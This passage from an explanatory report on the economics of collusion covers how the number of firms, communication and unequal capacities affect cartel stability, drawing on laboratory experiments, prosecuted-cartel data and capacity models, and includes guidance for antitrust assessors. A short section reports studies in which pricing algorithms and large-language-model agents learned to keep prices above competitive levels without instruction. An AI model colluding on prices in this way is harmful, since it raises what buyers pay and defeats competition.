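The players evidently responded to this risk. Across all versions with two options, cooperation fell steadily from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine. Full cooperation by everyone was fairly common in groups of two and three, but rare or absent in groups of four or more. The gap widened with practice, as cooperation rose by 29 percentage points in pairs and 45 in groups of three between the first seven games and the last seven, but did not rise in larger groups. Boczoń and colleagues found similar effects of this risk in 2024 with groups of two, four and ten.

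These findings conflict less with those of Hanaki and Masiliūnas than they seem to. Hanaki and Masiliūnas let players choose among 17 levels of output. When Martinez-Martinez and Normann similarly let players choose any degree of cooperation, rather than all or nothing, cooperation fell sharply, and each extra player reduced it by about 1 percentage point instead of almost 5. In both experiments, group size had little effect when there was little cooperation to begin with.

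Incentives and trust probably both matter. The number of firms can affect collusion by changing incentives even if trust stays the same, or by making trust riskier even if the incentive to cheat stays the same. An assessor therefore needs to calculate δ* and also ask whether each firm has good reason to expect all the others to take part. The sliding-scale result suggests that agreements to hold back "somewhat" may not work, because players who could start cautiously and build up cooperation mostly failed to do so.

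### Pricing algorithms

In simulations, pricing software also colluded less when there were more firms. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello tested simple learning programs in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). The programs learned by trial and error over hundreds of thousands of rounds, with no instruction to collude. On a scale where 0% is the Nash profit and 100% is the monopoly profit, they reached 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

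On the same measure, the students in Horstmann's price-setting markets with equal firms scored 81% with two firms, 61% with three and 39% with four. The programs' scores fell about as much as the students' when a third firm joined, but less when a fourth did. The comparison is rough because the two markets were not identical, but it suggests that an assessor should be slower to dismiss collusion among four firms if software sets their prices.

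Agents built on large language models can also keep prices high, as Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer reported in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Their main experiments used pairs of agents, so they do not show how much adding a third or fourth agent would affect prices.

### Applying the results to a real market

In Engel's data, the number of firms accounts for only about 11% of the variation in collusion between treatments, so it would be a mistake to treat four firms as a legal limit above which collusion is impossible. Small details of a market can matter as much. When Hanaki and Masiliūnas reversed the numbers that labelled the output choices, average output changed by about 9% of the Nash level, partly because players liked to choose 10. This change was several times larger than the change with group size.

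Firms may also settle, without planning to, on a price above the competitive level. In the experiment in *24*, two, three or four identical firms set prices in a market with a wide range of possible equilibrium prices. Average prices fell as the number of firms rose, but with more than two firms the most common market price was 24. A simple model in which firms imitate one another reproduced this, and predicted that prices would reach the competitive level only in the long run.

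Participants in these experiments typically earn between 10 and 20 euros, whereas a real price agreement can be worth millions. Engel notes that related games have usually given qualitatively similar results with high stakes. But larger profits can pay for better monitoring and make a fine worth risking. It is therefore hard to predict whether the experiments overstate or understate collusion in real markets.

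Experience may also matter. Waichman and colleagues ran a quantity-setting experiment with students and managers in 2014. By Horstmann's scores, students competed harder with three firms than with two, at −0.27 compared with −0.15. Managers scored −0.06 and −0.05, so a third firm made almost no difference to them. Managers didn't collude in either case, so the experiment provides little evidence that professionals are better at colluding.

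The length of a round in calendar time depends on how often firms in an industry set prices or bid. Firms that change prices daily complete 1,200 rounds in a little over three years, but firms that bid for a contract every five years will never get beyond the first few rounds, when even pairs in the laboratory tend to compete hard.

Sonntag and Zizzo (2014), in *Institutional Authority and Collusion*, call it a "collusion puzzle" that collusion collapses in laboratory markets with three or more firms but sometimes survives in real markets of that size. In their experiment, informal nudges from an authority led the people making production decisions to collude more, even with four firms. Most laboratory players have no superior to please, and in the standard test of group size they also cannot talk to their rivals.

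## What changes when the firms can talk

In the standard theory of collusion, a firm's C, D and P are the same whether or not it has promised to collude, so talking does not change δ*. Under competition law, however, talking is decisive. Firms that agree on a price by telephone risk heavy fines, while firms that reach the same price by watching one another have usually broken no law.

The laboratory evidence supports the law's distinction between explicit and tacit collusion. An assessor has to ask whether firms could talk to one another or would have to coordinate silently before deciding what a count of four or six firms implies about the risk of collusion.

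### Markets of two to eight sellers

Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, put 168 students in markets where 300 simulated buyers each bought one unit from the cheapest seller, at any price up to 100. Production cost nothing, and each seller could supply the whole market. Competition should therefore push the price to 0 or 1, while a monopolist would charge 100, so the average price also serves as a collusion score out of 100.

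In the main version, groups of two, four, six or eight played 29 rounds in silence. They then learned that they could exchange typed messages for a minute before each of the next 24 rounds. There were six groups of each size. The averages leave out the first five rounds.

| Number of firms | Average price, silent | Average price, talking | Gain from talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43 |
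| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 63 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54 |

All 24 groups charged more once they could talk. Practice does not explain the rise, because six other groups of four that never talked charged an average of about 3 in the first half and 6 in the second. Groups of eight firms that could talk kept the price slightly higher than groups of two that could not.

Among groups that talked, average prices still fell as the number of firms rose, but the decline was gradual and groups varied a great deal. Only the difference between two-firm and eight-firm groups was statistically significant. Prices were also close to all-or-nothing, which the averages don't show. Six-firm groups that talked sold at 99 or 100 in just over half the rounds and at 0 or 1 in about a fifth.

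The eight-firm result does not fit the theory well. After the 20th round of each half, the game had a five-in-six chance of continuing to another round, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0.83. That is just enough to sustain collusion among six price-setting firms under the 1 − 1/n formula, but eight firms need 0.875. The groups of eight still colluded for a while, though their price fell over time and averaged 39 in the last five rounds.

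### What the players used the chat for

Sellers used the chat mostly to name a price. In the first round with chat, every seller in 14 of the 24 markets charged 100, the obvious best price for them as a group. Without chat, no market of any size ever sold at 100 after the opening rounds, not even the pairs that did fairly well.

Five groups agreed to take turns instead of all charging the same price. In each round, one seller charged 99 and served every buyer while the rest charged 100. No player ever broke such an agreement, although in theory it is a little harder to sustain than a common price, because a firm that has just had its turn must wait for the next one. For eight firms, Fonseca and Normann put the threshold discount factor at 0.91 for taking turns and 0.875 for a common price.

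Players who had agreed on a common price of 100 sometimes cheated. The chance that the price would fall from 100 in any given round was about 5% with four firms and 23% with eight. Groups used the chat to restore the agreement, and after eight of 19 such breaches they kept the price at 99 or above in the following round. In one group of four, a player typed "YOU'VE BETRAYED MY TRUST COMPLETELY", and all four then went back to charging 100. In a pair, the cheater apologised and evened things up by offering to charge 100 in the next round while the other charged 99.

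Forgiveness can also undermine an agreement. One group of eight charged 100 for 12 rounds before a player undercut the others, apologised, and did it again in the next round, along with at least one other player. Two players threatened a price war but held off after others replied that everyone would earn more by sticking to 100. The two cut their price to zero after four rounds of cheating in a row, but this didn't help, and the price averaged 38 for the rest of the game.

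Theorists had predicted that firms able to renegotiate after a breach would be tempted to skip the punishment, and that if everyone expected this, nothing would deter cheating. Experiments have not found the effect to be strong in general, though. Talk seems to help collusion more by reassuring the players than it hurts by weakening the threat of punishment.

### How much they need to say

Firms collude much more effectively when they can talk directly than when they can only make public announcements. *The relative efficacy of price announcements and express communication for collusion* (Harrington, Hernan-Gonzalez and Kujal, 2016) compared the two, mainly in markets of two and three firms. *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) summarizes the study as finding that direct talk brought prices close to the monopoly level throughout,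 while non-binding announcements had only moderate effects, and only with two firms.

To sustain collusion, players also need to be able to tell each other how they would respond to what the other does. *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (Cooper and Kühn, 2009) reports an experiment in which some players could send only a limited set of messages that didn't let them explain this. Collusion among these players rose at first and then rapidly collapsed. Players with unrestricted chat also saw an early decline, but they reversed it over time.

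The effect of communication also depends on what the firms tell each other. In Freitag, Roux and Thöni (2020), prices rose substantially when firms exchanged soft information, such as statements of what they intended to do, but only slightly when they exchanged hard information, which the other firms could verify.

Players in laboratory experiments can chat at no charge or risk, whereas real conspirators have to be careful. Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen added sanctions in *Choosing between explicit cartel formation and tacit collusion* (2020) and found that players became less likely to discuss price fixing openly. Prices were lower where the talk was less explicit, so fines can do some good even when firms keep talking.

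Communication can also keep prices high after it ends. Fonseca and Normann ran six groups of four in the reverse order, with chat first. Their prices averaged 89 while they could talk and 67 after the chat closed, compared with 6 for groups of four that had never talked. The price was drifting down by the end, and with so few groups the difference just misses statistical significance. Even so, an assessor who finds that four firms no longer communicate should ask whether they used to. A court that estimates a cartel's harm by comparing prices before and after its break-up may also set damages too low, because the later prices may still be collusive.

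### Who gains most from talking

In the price-setting experiment, groups of four firms gained the most from talking. Pairs gained less because they already kept the price at about half the monopoly level without talking, and groups of eight gained less because they colluded less well even with chat. If firms weigh the gain from talking against the risk of a fine, cartels should be most common among medium-sized groups, although the smallest groups can most easily sustain collusion of some kind.

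The evidence that the gain from talking peaks at four firms is thin, though the idea is sensible. The difference between the gains with four firms and with two was only borderline statistically significant, and the gains with six and eight were not statistically distinguishable from the gain with two. The data do show that silent groups of four or more firms have a great deal to gain from talking.

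The peak also depends on adding up the gain across the whole market. The gain per firm falls steadily, from 22 with two firms to 19 with four, 10 with six and 7 with eight. The total is the right measure if each firm's fine rises with its sales, as it does in Europe and the United States. If the main deterrent is a fixed penalty, such as a prison sentence for a manager, the gain per firm matters more, and firms in small groups have the most reason to talk.

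Fonseca and colleagues repeated the test with firms that set quantities. In the Cournot example used earlier, if firms produce at the Nash level when silent and collude perfectly when they talk, talking raises their combined profit by 100 × ((n − 1)/(n + 1))². That is 11 with two firms, 36 with four and 51 with six. The gain keeps rising as more firms are added, but ever more slowly, towards the monopoly profit of 100.

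The experiment involved 180 students and ran for 24 rounds. Each condition had nine markets of two firms, nine markets of four firms and six markets of six firms. The table shows average profit per round.

| Number of firms | Profit per firm, silent | Profit per firm, talking | Profit per firm, full collusion | Gain per firm | Gain, whole market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,131 | 1,214 | 1,225 | 84 | 168 |
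| 4 | 386 | 596 | 613 | 210 | 841 |
| 6 | 164 | 382 | 408 | 218 | 1,308 |

The gain from talking rose with the number of firms, up to six, though the increase per firm from four to six was small. With chat, the number of firms made no reliable difference to the degree of collusion. Fonseca and colleagues suggest that cheating does less damage to agreements on quantity than to agreements on price. When one price-setting firm undercuts the others, they sell nothing that round, while a firm that overproduces only lowers the price for everyone. But the best quantity is harder to work out than the best price, and the players spent much of their time on it. The numbers 25, 12 and 8, each firm's best collusive output with two, four and six firms, were among the words that most distinguished one group size from another. Players in groups of six also referred to one another by letter more often, presumably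 to identify who had cheated.

Together, the two experiments support a fairly firm conclusion that four or six similar firms are too many to collude silently in most laboratory markets, but can still form a cartel when they can talk.

### Why prosecuted cartels are larger

Real cartels tend to have many more members than the pairs of firms that collude without talking in laboratory experiments. Davies and Olczak (2008), in *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, studied 41 cartels that the European Commission prosecuted between 1990 and 2006. The cartels had 6.1 members on average, and 85% had fewer than ten. In a comparison sample from the economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow, the median cartel had eight members and 63% had fewer than ten.

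The members were often unequal too. Davies and Olczak compared the cartels with the Commission's merger decisions, in which it had expected tacit collusion almost only where two firms of similar size would dominate the market. Only five of the 41 cartels fitted that description. Another 11 had a leader so large that the Commission would have worried about that firm alone, typically one with about half the cartel's sales and no rival above a fifth. The remaining 25 would have raised neither concern. These shares are of the cartel's sales, not the market's, so they overstate the members' market shares, although the median cartel covered about 90% of its market.

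Data on prosecuted cartels are not enough to show that large, unequal groups collude more readily than small, equal ones. A cartel enters the sample only if its members decided to form it, an authority detected it and a prosecution succeeded, and each of these steps can bias the comparison.

Suppose there are 100 markets with two firms and 100 with six. The firms collude silently in 60 of the two-firm markets and form a cartel in another 10. In the six-firm markets, they collude silently in 2 and form a cartel in 20. If the authorities catch half of all cartels, they will prosecute 5 two-firm cartels and 10 six-firm cartels. The court records will then contain twice as many six-firm cartels as two-firm cartels, although firms colluded in 70 of the two-firm markets and only 22 of the six-firm markets.

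The figures are invented, but the Commission's cases fit the same pattern. Silent collusion is usually legal and never reaches court, and two similar firms are the most able to manage it. This makes the five cartels between pairs of similar firms the odd cases. Davies and Olczak ask why those firms broke the law when they might have colluded legally, and suggest that earlier silent collusion may have failed. There is some evidence that prices tend to fall before a cartel forms, which would be consistent with this.

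Levenstein and Suslow's 2006 survey found no simple relationship between concentration and collusion. Another explanation they offered is that collusion may affect concentration, because a cartel softens competition and so allows more firms to survive. A cartel with ten members when it was prosecuted may have had that many because its high prices kept some of them in business.

Evidence on how long cartels last needs similar caution. Garrod and Olczak cite American studies from the 1970s as evidence that cartels with more members tended to survive longer. Those studies do little to show that adding members strengthens an agreement, because large groups that organise badly may collapse before anyone notices them, leaving mainly the well-run ones to be studied.

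### When the risk of a cartel is worth taking

Garrod and Olczak modelled firms that can collude either without communicating or by forming a cartel. Each firm has limited capacity and sees only its own sales, while total demand varies unpredictably, so firms that don't communicate sometimes start a price war when nobody has cheated. Cartel members avoid this by showing one another their sales figures, but they risk a fine.

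To see why the number of firms matters, suppose the firms can produce 100 units in total, buyers will pay up to 1 per unit, and demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 89 and 95 units. Two equal firms can produce 50 each. If one undercuts the other and sells all 50, its rival sells 45 at most, so sales below 45 are suspicious. When both keep to the agreement, each sells between 44.5 and 47.5 units, and sales fall below 45 only if demand is below 90, which happens one time in six.

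Five equal firms can each produce 20 units. A cheater that sells 20 leaves at most 75 for the other four, or 18.75 each. But when all five are honest, each sells between 17.8 and 19 units, and less than 18.75 about 79% of the time. The table applies the model's formulas to these figures, ignoring fines for now.

| Number of equal firms | Honest sales look suspicious | Joint profit, silent | Joint profit, cartel | δ*, silent | δ*, cartel |
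|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 90.4 | 92 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 58% | 80.8 | 92 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 72% | 71.2 | 92 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 79% | 61.6 | 92 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 83% | 52 (competition) | 92 | none | 0.17 |

Forming a cartel is worthwhile if it raises the firms' combined profits by more than the expected fine. If the authorities catch the cartel in one period out of ten and fine its members 50 in total, the expected cost is 5 per period. Two firms would gain only 1.6 from a cartel, so they don't form one, but three would gain 11.2 and have reason to take the risk.

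Fines also make a cartel harder to hold together. In the model, a member that cheats reports the cartel as well, because the first to confess escapes punishment. For three firms, an expected fine of 5 therefore raises the cartel's threshold from 0.33 to 0.54.

Inequality between firms, like a larger number of firms, raises the gain from forming a cartel, because a small firm's cheating is harder to spot. If the two firms had capacities of 55 and 45 instead of 50 each, the gain would rise from 1.6 to 3.7. The model can thus explain why the prosecuted cartels have many members of unequal size, since such firms cannot do well without talking to each other.

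The cartel thresholds in the table fall as the number of firms rises because the model divides a fixed capacity among them, as Kühn described. Firms in the model talk only to share sales figures. In Fonseca and Normann's experiments, players could already see every price after each round, so the whole benefit of talking came from agreeing on terms, reassuring each other and settling disputes. A real cartel can benefit in all these ways, so the model may understate what its members gain.

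### What organisation adds

Many cartels have worked to obtain the information that the model's silent firms lack. Garrod and Olczak cite cartels in vitamins, graphite electrodes, plasterboard, carbonless paper, copper plumbing tubes and zinc phosphate, whose members monitored one another's sales. Members that can compare sales can divide the market by quota, since each can see whether the others have kept to their shares. They can also compensate a firm that has lost out, as the apologetic student did by letting a partner take the next round's buyers.

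The Sugar Institute shows how many firms can collude when they are organised. It had 14 refiners, far more than have ever colluded silently in the experiments described here. By the formula for price-setting firms, 14 equal members would need a discount factor of about 0.93 to sustain collusion. The Institute's rules on discounts, such as the one on water-damaged sugar, defined specific acts as violations instead of leaving refiners with a vague duty to hold back.

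The refiners still cheated often. According to research by David Genesove and Wallace Mullin, which Fonseca and Normann compare with their own results, the refiners communicated extensively and cheating rarely led to punishment. Firms that cannot talk have little choice but to answer a suspicious price with a price cut of their own. The refiners could first ask what had happened, so a single breach, or a misunderstanding that looked like one, did not have to end the agreement.

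## How to measure unequal capacities and find the firm most tempted to cheat

A firm that undercuts its rivals gains only if it can supply the extra customers. If it already sells 50 units and can make only 55, cheating raises its profit by a tenth at most. If it can make 100, it can double its profit until the others respond. The more spare capacity its rivals have, the more they can hurt it by cutting prices and taking its customers. Rivals already producing at full capacity can do it little harm.

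A firm with more spare capacity gains more from cheating on an agreement, but it can also punish a rival's cheating more severely. A large firm with small rivals is therefore often the most tempted to cheat, because it gains the most and faces the weakest punishment.

### Too little capacity and too much

*Price Setting Supergames with Capacity Constraints* (Brock and Scheinkman, 1985) studies what happens when more firms join a market and each brings the same capacity. An extra firm reduces the others' shares of the collusive profit, but it also increases what each of them would lose if the cartel failed. Their 1981 working paper gives formulas that fit the earlier example, in which the price is 20 minus total output and production costs nothing. Suppose the firms set prices and each can make 4 units. Two firms can make only 8 units, less than the 10 a monopolist would sell, so they have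 no reason to restrict output. The table shows what happens with more firms.

| Number of firms | Profit colluding (C) | Profit cheating (D) | Profit under punishment (P) | δ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3 | 40 | 32 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 25 | 40 | 16 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 20 | 40 | 4 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 16.7 | 40 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 40 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 10 | 40 | 0 | 0.75 |

With three firms, the others can punish a cheater most by running at full capacity. That lowers the price only to 8, and the cheater still earns 32 a period, almost as much as it earned by colluding. Competition among five firms is far more damaging. With six or more firms, competition reduces profits to zero, so adding another firm shrinks each firm's share without making the punishment any harsher.

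Harsher punishments would not change these figures. Lambson (1987) found in *Optimal Penal Codes in Price-setting Supergames with Capacity Constraints* that credible punishments can push firms down to their "security level", the profit a firm can guarantee itself whatever its rivals do. In this example, ordinary competition already leaves every firm at that level.

Brock and Scheinkman also point out that collusion need not become harder when the number of firms and the number of buyers both double. Twelve firms in a market twice the size would have a threshold of 0.58, the same as six firms here, because each would earn the same from colluding and would still make no profit under competition. An assessor therefore needs to compare capacity with demand before drawing conclusions from the number of firms.

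### A threshold for unequal firms

Compte, Jenny and Rey (2003), in *Capacity constraints, Mergers and Collusion*, extended this analysis to firms of different sizes. In their model, M buyers each want one unit and will pay up to 1 for it. The firms have no costs, set prices and can see what the others charge. Total capacity exceeds M, since otherwise every firm could sell all it made at the full price. The threshold takes four steps to calculate:

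1. Cap each firm's capacity at M. Compte and colleagues call the result its relevant capacity, because a firm that could serve the whole market three times over gains no more by cheating than one that could serve it once.
2. Add up the relevant capacities to get K.
3. Leave out the largest firm and check whether the others together could supply M.
4. If they could, δ* = 1 − M/K. If not, δ* is the largest firm's relevant capacity divided by K.

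Both formulas follow from the usual C, D and P. If the firms divide the market in proportion to relevant capacity, each sells a fraction M/K of what it could, while a cheater sells all it can. If the firms can serve the whole market without the largest one, they can also serve it without any one of the others. A cheater then earns nothing in a price war, so P is zero and the threshold is 1 − M/K. When every firm could serve the whole market alone, K is n times M, and the formula becomes the familiar 1 − 1/n.

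If the smaller firms cannot serve everyone, some buyers must buy from the largest firm. It can charge them the full price even during a price war, so P is M minus the smaller firms' total capacity. Substituting this into the formula for δ* shows that δ* equals the largest firm's share of K.

The next table applies the steps to a market with 100 buyers and a total capacity of 180. It shows the profits of the largest firm, or of any one firm when all three are equal.

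| Capacities | Profit colluding | Profit cheating | Profit under punishment | δ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 60 / 60 | 33.3 | 60 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 40 / 60 / 80 | 44.4 | 80 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 30 / 60 / 90 | 50 | 90 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 30 / 30 / 120 | 62.5 | 100 | 40 | 0.63 |

With capacities of 40, 60 and 80, the two smaller firms can still supply exactly 100 units, so the threshold is the same as for equal firms. It rises once the smaller firms can no longer supply 100 units between them. In the last market, the largest firm can make 120 units but has only 100 buyers, so K is 160. This firm gains 37.5 by cheating and then loses 22.5 a period, whereas a cheater in the equal market gains 26.7 and then loses 33.3 a period. The equal firms could sustain their agreement at any interest rate up to 125% per period, compared with 60% for the most unequal firms.

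In this model, how the smaller firms divide their capacity does not affect the threshold. Capacities of 45, 45 and 90 give the same threshold as 30, 60 and 90.

With proportional shares and these punishments, the small firms have the same threshold as the large one. The large firm is still harder to discipline, because the others may be able to devise a harsher punishment for a small firm but cannot take away the buyers whom only the largest firm can serve. Lambson (1994) showed in *Some Results on Optimal Penal Codes in Asymmetric Bertrand Supergames* that even the best-designed punishments leave the largest firm with its security level.

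### Why shares should follow capacity

Suppose the firms with capacities of 40, 60 and 80 agreed to split sales equally, at 33.3 units each. The smallest firm would be nearly full and would need a discount factor of only 0.17 to keep to the agreement. The largest would have more than half its capacity idle and would need 0.58, so the threshold for the group would be 0.58. Moving sales from the smallest firm to the largest lowers this threshold until all three firms use the same fraction of their capacity, when it reaches 0.44.

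More patient firms can depart somewhat from this rule. When a price war leaves every firm with no profit, each firm must sell at least 1 − δ of its relevant capacity. At a δ of 0.6, the three firms need at least 16, 24 and 32 units, or 72 in total, so they can divide the other 28 however they like, within their capacities. At a δ of 0.44, these minimums use up the whole market.

The rule is less exact when the smaller firms cannot serve everyone. Giving the largest firm more than its proportional share would offset the weaker punishment it faces, but leave the others with more idle capacity. Compte and colleagues find that proportional shares are still best if the firms keep the same shares during punishments. Lambson allows any credible punishment and finds that the largest firm uses a larger fraction of its capacity than the others do when collusion is only just sustainable and no firm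 can serve the market alone. The difference may be small. For capacities of 30, 60 and 90, such an arrangement could lower the threshold from 0.50 to 0.47 at best, with the largest firm selling about 52 units instead of 50.

A cartel can collapse because one member wants a larger market share than it has. Harrington, Hüschelrath and colleagues (2014), in *The Discontent Cartel Member and Cartel Collapse*, argue that this happened to the German cement cartel of 1991 to 2002. Cartels often fix their members' relative positions at the start, which frustrates any member that wants to grow. Readymix was such a member, and its repeated deviations led to the cartel's collapse.

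Tying shares to capacity also gives members a reason to argue about capacity. OPEC+, an alliance of 21 oil-exporting countries, hired an American consulting firm to assess how much each member could sustainably produce, as a basis for future quotas. Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets* (2026) reports that the work took two years and that Iraq rejected its figure as too low. On 29 November 2026, the members put off the decision, citing market "uncertainty" (Al-Monitor, *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision*, 2026), but Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler's *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (2026) reports that Iraq had held up the assessment.

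Firms may even build plant they don't expect to use. *Cartels, Profits and Excess Capacity* (Osborne and Pitchik, 1987) models a cartel whose members hold unused capacity because it makes their threats more damaging and wins them better terms. Idle plant in a market with high prices therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agreement is about to fail.

### When inequality or extra firms help

Inequality can make collusion easier if capacity is ample. Three firms that can each serve all 100 buyers have a threshold of 0.67. If the same 300 units of capacity are split 60, 60 and 180, the threshold falls to 0.55. The largest firm can use only 100 of its 180 units to cheat, because there are only 100 buyers. The two small firms have less to gain by cheating than they did with 100 units each, but together they can still punish the large firm by supplying all the buyers.

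The most favourable split of this total is 50, 50 and 200, which gives a threshold of 0.50. If the small firms were any smaller, they could not serve the whole market together, and the threshold would rise again. The large firm would also have to accept a smaller share of sales than of capacity. With capacities of 60, 60 and 180, it has 60% of the capacity but should get only about 45% of the sales, since shares follow relevant capacity.

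Extra firms can help collusion when capacity is tight. Suppose equal firms have a total capacity of 120 for 100 buyers. The threshold is 0.50 with two firms, 0.33 with three, 0.25 with four, 0.20 with five and 0.17 with six, after which it stops falling. However many firms there are, each already sells five-sixths of what it can make, so none has much room to cheat. The threshold falls because the punishment gets harsher. If one of two firms cheats, the other can supply only 60 buyers, so the cheater still earns 40 a period during the punishment, compared with 50 before. With six firms, the other five can supply all 100 buyers and leave the cheater with nothing.

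Kühn described this effect. It does not show whether six firms could agree on terms or trust one another, which the experiments in earlier sections suggest is the harder part of collusion.

When capacity is this tight, inequality makes collusion harder, and Compte and colleagues show that this result doesn't depend on their assumption of constant shares. Punishing a small firm severely requires low prices, which cost a large firm a lot, so the large firm may refuse to take part. With three firms, equal capacities are strictly better for collusion than any split in which the smallest firm has less than two-thirds of the largest firm's capacity.

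A change in demand can move a market from one case to the other. For three firms with 60 units each, the threshold is 0.44 with 100 buyers, 0.56 if a slump reduces them to 80, and 0.33 if a boom raises them to 120. In the slump, each firm has more idle capacity, so it has more to gain by cheating. Beyond 120 buyers, the threshold stays at 0.33 because two firms can no longer serve everyone, and the weaker punishment offsets the smaller temptation. An assessment made at the peak of a boom may not hold a year later if demand has fallen.

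### When firms see only their own sales

In the model of Compte and colleagues, every firm notices a price cut at once, so the smallest firm has no special importance. In *Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Asymmetric Firms*, Garrod and Olczak (2017) instead assume that each firm sees only its own sales, as in their model of cartels described earlier. The smallest firm then matters too, because its cheating is the hardest to detect.

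Suppose the firms can make 100 units in total and demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 90 and 94. If all of them charge the same price, each sells between 90% and 94% of its capacity. If a firm with 40 units undercuts the others, they sell at most 54 of their 60 units, or 90%, so they can tell that someone cheated. If the cheater has only 20 units, the others may sell as many as 74 of their 80 units, or 92.5%. Firms sell less than that more than half the time when nobody cheats, so the others cannot always tell that someone did.

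If firms start a price war whenever their sales are low enough to suggest cheating, the threshold becomes the largest firm's share of capacity divided by the probability that sales do not trigger a price war when no firm cheats. The formula assumes that even the smallest firm is needed to meet demand.

| Capacities | Honest sales look suspicious | δ*, firms see all prices | δ*, firms see only their own sales |
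|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3 / 33.3 / 33.3 | 25% | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 30 / 30 / 40 | 36% | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 25 / 35 / 40 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 20 / 40 / 40 | 63% | 0.40 | none |

The last three markets have the same largest firm and differ only in how the other two divide their capacity. That division affects the threshold only when prices are secret. In that case, cutting the smallest firm's capacity from 30 units to 25 raises the threshold from 0.62 to 0.80, and at 20 units even perfectly patient firms cannot collude. The assessor therefore needs to find out whether firms can see one another's actual prices, including discounts from the list price, before deciding whether the smallest firm's capacity matters.

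Buyers can pay more in a market that fails this test than in one that passes it. If one firm has 70 units and its only rival has 30, they cannot collude in this model, but the large firm has so many captive buyers that the average price under competition is about 96% of the monopoly price. The firms with 30, 30 and 40 units can collude, yet their average price is at most about 95% of the monopoly price because false alarms repeatedly trigger price wars. Garrod and Olczak show that this reversal can occur when demand fluctuates enough. An assessor who wants to protect buyers therefore has to estimate the price under competition as well as the chance of collusion.

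### An experiment with unequal firms

In *Mergers, Asymmetries and Collusion* (2008), Fonseca and Normann tested the effect of unequal capacities in an experiment with 60 participants at Royal Holloway, University of London. Every market had 300 simulated buyers, who would pay up to 100, and a total capacity of 402 units. The experimenters divided this capacity in four ways and ran six markets of each kind. The players stayed in the same groups for at least 30 rounds, after which each round had a five-in-six chance of being followed by another. They knew every firm's capacity and saw everyone's prices and profits after each round.

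With these capacities, ordinary competition does not push the price to zero, because no firm's rivals can serve all 300 buyers. The price does not settle at a single level either. A firm with 268 units facing a rival with 134 can always sell 166 units at 100, so it should never sell its full output for less than about 62. Above that level, each firm should vary its price unpredictably to avoid being undercut. The table compares the average price this would produce with the prices players charged from the eleventh round on. The last column gives the collusion score from the earlier section on laboratory markets, measured from the Nash level.

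| Capacities | δ* | Average price, Nash level | Average price, actual | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 134 / 134 / 134 | 0.33 | 32.0 | 64.7 | 0.48 |
| 108 / 134 / 160 | 0.40 | 47.9 | 43.6 | −0.08 |
| 201 / 201 | 0.50 | 66.0 | 78.4 | 0.37 |
| 134 / 268 | 0.67 | 83.0 | 73.4 | −0.57 |

Equal firms charged more than the Nash level, and unequal firms charged less. For a given number of firms, inequality lowered the price by about 12, although competition alone should have raised it. For a given degree of equality, two firms charged about 20 more than three. Neither effect is likely to be due to chance. When a market goes from three equal firms to one large and one small, the two effects work against each other, and the resulting rise in price could easily have been chance.

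Two firms charged more than three, but competition between two firms should produce higher prices here even without collusion. The higher prices therefore don't necessarily contradict the model, even though the thresholds are higher for two firms. Measured from the Nash level, three equal firms colluded slightly more than two, though six markets of each kind are too few to support a firm conclusion.

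The fall in price among unequal firms is good evidence that inequality made these markets more competitive, but weaker evidence that it did so by breaking agreements, because there were few agreements. Even in the markets with equal firms, all the players charged the same price in only 12 of 480 cases, and never twice in a row. In the markets with capacities of 268 and 134, about one price in six was below the theoretical minimum of about 62, so some players were competing harder than was in their interest. The players' effective discount factor was 0.83, above all four thresholds, so collusion was theoretically possible in every market. Fonseca and Normann tested the looser idea that a lower threshold makes collusion more likely.

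*Collusive Equilibrium in the Great Salt Duopoly* (Rees, 1993) uses data from an official inquiry to examine the two British producers of white salt, which had limited capacity and sold the same product. Models of one-period competition did not fit their behaviour, but threats of later punishment readily explained it. The data did not support joint profit maximisation by the two firms, so a working agreement need not be the most profitable one.

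### What to measure

An assessor can apply these results with a few figures for each firm:

- Demand at the collusive price, which is lower than demand at today's price if competition is still working.
- The extra output the firm could deliver before its rivals noticed and responded. Stocks count, and so does plant that it could restart quickly. Output already promised to other customers does not.
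- The output its rivals could add once they did respond. They may have longer to do this than the cheater had, so a plant that takes three months to restart may be useless for cheating but useful for punishment.
- The share the firm would get under the agreement, divided by its relevant capacity. When the rivals of each firm can serve the whole market, the firm with the lowest ratio is the most tempted to cheat. When they cannot, the assessor should work out C, D and P for each firm and compare the thresholds.

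The capacity figures that firms publish may be misleading, since a firm bargaining for a larger quota gains by overstating them. Peak output over a recent month or two is a useful check.

Market shares are a poor substitute for capacities, though they are easier to find. Suppose three firms each sell a third of a market with 100 buyers. If each can make 60 units, the threshold is 0.44. If two can make 35 units and the third can make 110, with shares unchanged, the third firm's threshold is 0.95, because it could triple its profit by cheating and would earn almost as much during the punishment as it did by colluding.

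The firm most tempted to cheat may not be the one with the largest share. A firm selling 50 units at full capacity gains nothing by cutting its price. If its two rivals each sell 25 units and can make 65, they are the most likely to cheat, with a threshold of 0.62. Compte and colleagues examined the French bottled-water market because of Nestlé's takeover of Perrier. In 1991, Perrier sold about 36% of the water but could have supplied more than twice the whole market.

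## How unequal costs and products complicate the terms

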